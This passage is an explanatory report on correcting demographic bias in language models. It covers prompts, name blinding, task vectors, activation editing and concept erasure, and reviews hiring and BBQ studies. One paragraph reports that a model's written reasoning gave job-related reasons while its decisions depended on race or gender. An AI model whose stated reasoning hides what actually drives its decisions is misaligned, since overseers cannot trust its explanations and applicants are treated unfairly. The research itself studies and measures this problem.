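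There is some evidence that further training on a small amount of data also works for text models. Trhlik and colleagues continued training BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, on 10 million words of Wikipedia with swapped copies added. That is well under 1% of the amount BERT originally learned from. Its stereotype scores fell, more for swaps of gender than of race, but it lost some language skill. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, training on fewer than 5,000 questions moved a language model's political answers from one extreme to the other. Further training can clearly change what a model says, but neither result shows that it has the same effect as repairing the whole corpus, because nobody compared the two on the same model.

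### A decisive experiment

To measure how much the data contribute to unfair decisions, researchers would need to train several large language models that differ only in the repair. One would be trained on the original corpus, another on a version with mentions of groups swapped, and a third on a version with the same amount of random duplication. A fourth could be trained on the original corpus, with the repaired text added only at the end. Researchers would need to train each version with several random seeds, since chance alone can move bias scores by several points.

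The researchers would then have to judge the models on decisions, such as matched job applications, salary estimates and advice to people who write in different dialects. They could test the base models first, as Bone and colleagues did for hiring. Size matters in these tests because a small model may choose almost at random, which will make it look fair whatever data it was trained on. In the hiring study, the applicants' characteristics, including their qualifications, explained 28% of the variation in the choices of Qwen 3.5's base model but only 3% in those of Moonlight's. Giving every version identical post-training would make the decisions more consistent and show whether the effects of the repair last.

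Training time is the main obstacle. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to train before post-training, so training it on four corpora with three seeds each would take more than 18 months if the runs were done one after another on the same computers. Researchers could first try repairs on small models like those of Trhlik and colleagues, which take about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and then choose which repairs to test on larger models.

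The researchers would also have to measure how strongly the repaired corpus still linked women with lower pay. If the link was gone but the model trained on that corpus still offered women less, the cause would have to be in learning or post-training. If some of the link remained, the same result would show only that the repair was incomplete.

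## Whether a trained model can be corrected

Retraining a large model on a repaired corpus takes weeks or months, so people who find that a model is unfair usually try to correct it instead. Yahia and colleagues found that stored stereotypes survive post-training, and concluded that effective debiasing has to happen in pre-training. If they are right, later corrections only hide the bias, which could reappear when circumstances change. But if later stages of training determine how a model treats each group, they can also change that treatment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* concludes that the direction of hiring bias is not a fixed property of language models, since successive OpenAI models favoured White names, then Black names, then neither.

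Both sides could be partly right. In the simplified hiring model described earlier, a correction may bring $b$, the weight on a group's association, to zero without changing the association. Applicants then get equal treatment only while $b$ stays at zero for every employer, job and prompt.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. They gave models real résumés of IT workers under names that signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In this simple test the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less.

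Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details and the same instructions, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B went from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

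The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page contributed to the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size. The gaps may have been smaller in the simple test partly because it was too easy to pass. The open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, which leaves little room for a gap, while Mistral accepted only 40% in the realistic test. If a name changed the odds of acceptance by the same factor in both tests, a 2-point gap in the simple test would grow to about 4 points in the realistic one. Most of the rise to 11 points must therefore come from a stronger effect of the name.

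Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. In one realistic test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the race or gender signalled, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and leadership, but rejected Todd Baker, citing a dated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

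An instruction to ignore gender also failed to remove the bias in a Japanese setting. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 women's and 12 men's names. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the gap fell to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the instruction reduced the gap by at most about 0.07, so more than half of it remained. But the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

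Instructions can also shrink an average gap while making individual decisions less consistent. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, including them moved the log-odds of a yes up or down by an average of 1.34, enough to turn a 50% chance into 79% or 21%.

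Telling Qwen to ignore race and gender increased the average shift to 2.49, and asking what it would have decided without that information increased it to 5.46. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The instructions did reduce some groups' average advantage, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were withheld. Not all of this shift is discrimination, because the instructions often made a model more likely to say yes to everyone.

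### Hiding names and other cues

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a filter to replace each name with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap, but that result was guaranteed because the women's and men's résumés differed only in the names. The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it, so the researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of this comparison.

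Real résumés contain other signs of who wrote them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They first tested whether models could infer an applicant's group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 when inferring ethnicity from languages alone. Languages revealed almost nothing about gender (0.47), but adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

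Eighteen models then compared or scored the applicants. They generally ranked Chinese and White men highest and Malay and Indian applicants lowest. When the models scored applicants one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the opposite with names. Post-training may have made models careful about names but not about subtler cues, perhaps including dialect. However, the two studies also differ in country, task and most of their models.

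An employer might reasonably consider a robotics club relevant to some jobs, but Tan and colleagues also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that required none of those languages. The models chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. Deleting languages and hobbies would remove these cues, but also information that some jobs need. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even without information about group membership.

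A language model can also consult a blinded copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer that a fresh copy would give to a version of the request without race or gender. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and no group had a significant advantage afterwards. The method worked less well when the models had to write the redacted request themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time, and a third of the requests it wrote still contained a gendered pronoun. An employer would do better to have separate software remove the cues every time, but any cue the software missed would still reach the copy.

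### Further training

Developers can repeat supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning with fairness as the goal. A stranger method, called a task vector, first trains a copy of the model to be more biased. If $\theta$ is the original set of parameters and $\theta_{\text{biased}}$ is the copy's, the corrected model is

$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta).$$

A parameter that rose from 0.50 to 0.53 in the biased copy therefore falls to 0.47 in the corrected model.

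Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four kinds of training with four kinds of prompt. One of their tests used ambiguous BBQ questions, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is productive. The table shows the percentage of answers that did not follow the stereotype, and the change in accuracy on a reading test in percentage points:

| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama's reading accuracy |
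|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 44.3% | – |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 52.6% | 46.7% | Not tested |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 82.8% | 87.2% | Not tested |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5% | 80.7% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 44.4% | −0.03 |
| Preference tuning | 58.6% | 43.4% | +0.34 |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 64.6% | −22.57 |
| Safety training with reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 38.8% | −1.95 |

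Llama began at about 50%, the score a model would get by picking one of the two people at random. Task vectors often reduced stereotyped answers but seriously damaged the models' abilities. On average, prompts worked better than training in every model that received both, and they worked better still in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

The tasks differ from those in the hiring studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model can safely answer a BBQ question by saying that nobody can tell, and a prompt only has to remind it of that option. A hiring model has to accept or reject the candidate, and neither choice is obviously fair. The score also counts every answer that goes against a stereotype as unbiased, so a model that always called the wheelchair user productive would get 100%.

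The comparison may also underrate training. For three of the four methods, Xu and colleagues used short stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet, which look nothing like the test questions. Developers who want fair hiring could train on hiring decisions instead.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. They ran short descriptions of decisions through each model, varying the people's race or gender, and recorded the activations at each layer. The difference between the average activations for two groups, such as White and Black people, gives a direction that represents race. After rescaling, they had a direction $u_d$ of length 1 for race and another for gender.

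Next they measured how far each group's average lies along its direction and took the midpoint, $m_d$. Whenever the model runs, the edit changes every activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle - m_d\big)\,u_d,$$

where $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If the White average is at 3 and the Black average at 1, every activation moves to 2, whoever the applicant is. The edit applies to every token at every layer.

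In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. Models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit shrank this gap too, although the researchers had not used college affiliation to build it. This suggests that the models represent names and colleges partly in the same way.

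The edit reduced general ability by different amounts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate also rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if two groups' acceptance rates are 12 points apart, moving both to a rate in between would change the average by at most 6 points. This model's average rose by 13, so the edit probably made it more lenient towards everyone.

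The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. An edit that is always on would also affect medical advice, where a patient's sex can matter.

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. Suppose half the activations for men are +1 on some scale and half are −1, while all those for women are 0. Both averages are 0, so there is no direction to remove, but a program that measures the distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that linear methods like this protect only against linear classifiers.

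Their own method trains one network to compress each activation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the person's gender. The first network is penalized when the compressed version contains gender, so it learns to keep everything else. They tested the method on short biographies processed by BERT. A new classifier could identify gender only 56% of the time, about as well as chance, while another could identify the person's profession 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, at the same level of protection, a classifier could identify profession about 61% of the time.

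This standard is much stricter than requiring a small gap in decisions, but Simai and colleagues did not test hiring decisions. Their guarantee also assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of group membership. Career breaks and dialect are related to gender and race, so erasing every trace of gender or race would also erase some facts about people's lives.

### Steering images and adjusting decisions

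The simplest correction for image generators is to add a demographic term to some prompts before the generator processes them. Suppose 10% of the engineers in its images are women, and the software adds "woman" to a share $a$ of the requests. Women's share becomes $a + 0.1(1-a)$, which reaches 50% when $a$ is 44%. The same rule would raise women's share of nurses from 80% to 89%, so a developer who wants parity has to specify a gender in every prompt, "woman" in half and "man" in the other half. The software also has to recognise requests that already determine who should appear, which Google's Gemini failed to do.

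Another option is to steer the generator itself, as Kim and colleagues did by shifting the prediction it makes without a prompt. This avoids rewriting the user's words, but it still needs checking at every guidance scale people use.

When a model scores job applicants, a company can leave the model unchanged and adjust the scores afterwards. If women score 0.16 points too high, it can subtract 0.16 from their scores. This fixes the average but not the individual errors that Christian and Mazor measured. A single adjustment would also miss gaps that cancel out across jobs, as in the study of 98 American occupations, so the company would need a separate one for each job. It would also have to know each applicant's group, and in the United States the Civil Rights Act could prohibit such adjustments. Having a person review the decisions avoids that legal problem, but *Linguistic Triggers* reports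 that human review doesn't reliably reduce these biases.

### Corrections that make something else worse

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four corrections to ten models, each time targeting stereotypes about either gender, race, religion or profession. They then scored the models on all four subjects with a measure that rewards both balance and coherent language. The score for the targeted subject improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other subjects worsened significantly in 31.5%. Some of the decline reflects less coherent language rather than more prejudice. The test also had only 78 items on religion.

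One of the corrections resembled the edit by Karvonen and Marks, but it reduced stereotyping of its target in only 42.5% of runs. Chand and colleagues changed only the last five layers and derived their directions from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", which may explain some of the difference. They also measured preferences between sentences rather than decisions.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used preference tuning to train three models on BBQ questions about gender, then tested them on nine other characteristics. Average accuracy rose in all three models. On ambiguous questions, however, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three, and accuracy on sexual orientation and disability fell in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed these declines. Accuracy doesn't show whether the new mistakes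 followed stereotypes.

Making a model less aware of a group can also make its bias worse. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Llama 3 70B in which the post-trained model often failed to register race in its early layers when the context was ambiguous. The study suggests that this kept the model's safeguards from activating and so increased its implicit bias.

### How to tell removal from concealment

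Blinding is the most dependable of these corrections for the cue it removes, and activation editing has the best results when other cues remain. Instructions alone fail in realistic hiring. Fine-tuning aimed at hiring decisions might work, but these studies did not test it. The success of activation editing counts against the claim that only pre-training can fix unfair decisions. But the edit does not change the model's parameters, so the old gaps would presumably return if someone switched it off.

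To show that a bias is gone, researchers would have to finalize the correction and then test it on employers, jobs and cues not used to develop it. The tests should include demanding selection thresholds, since a model that accepts nearly everyone can look fair. They should also compare each decision with that of a blinded copy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

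The next step would be to train new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the corrected model's activations to see whether they can still identify the group. A classifier trained before the correction isn't enough, because the information may now be encoded in a part of the activations that the classifier doesn't use. If a new classifier succeeds, the information is still there, and a different prompt could bring it back into use. This wouldn't prove that the model still discriminates, since a model can encode that a name is a woman's without using that information in its decision about her.

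Finally, researchers could fine-tune the corrected model on a small amount of prejudiced text and do the same to a model trained from the start on a repaired corpus. If the old gaps returned in the corrected model much faster than they appeared in the other model, the corrected model had probably kept the associations.
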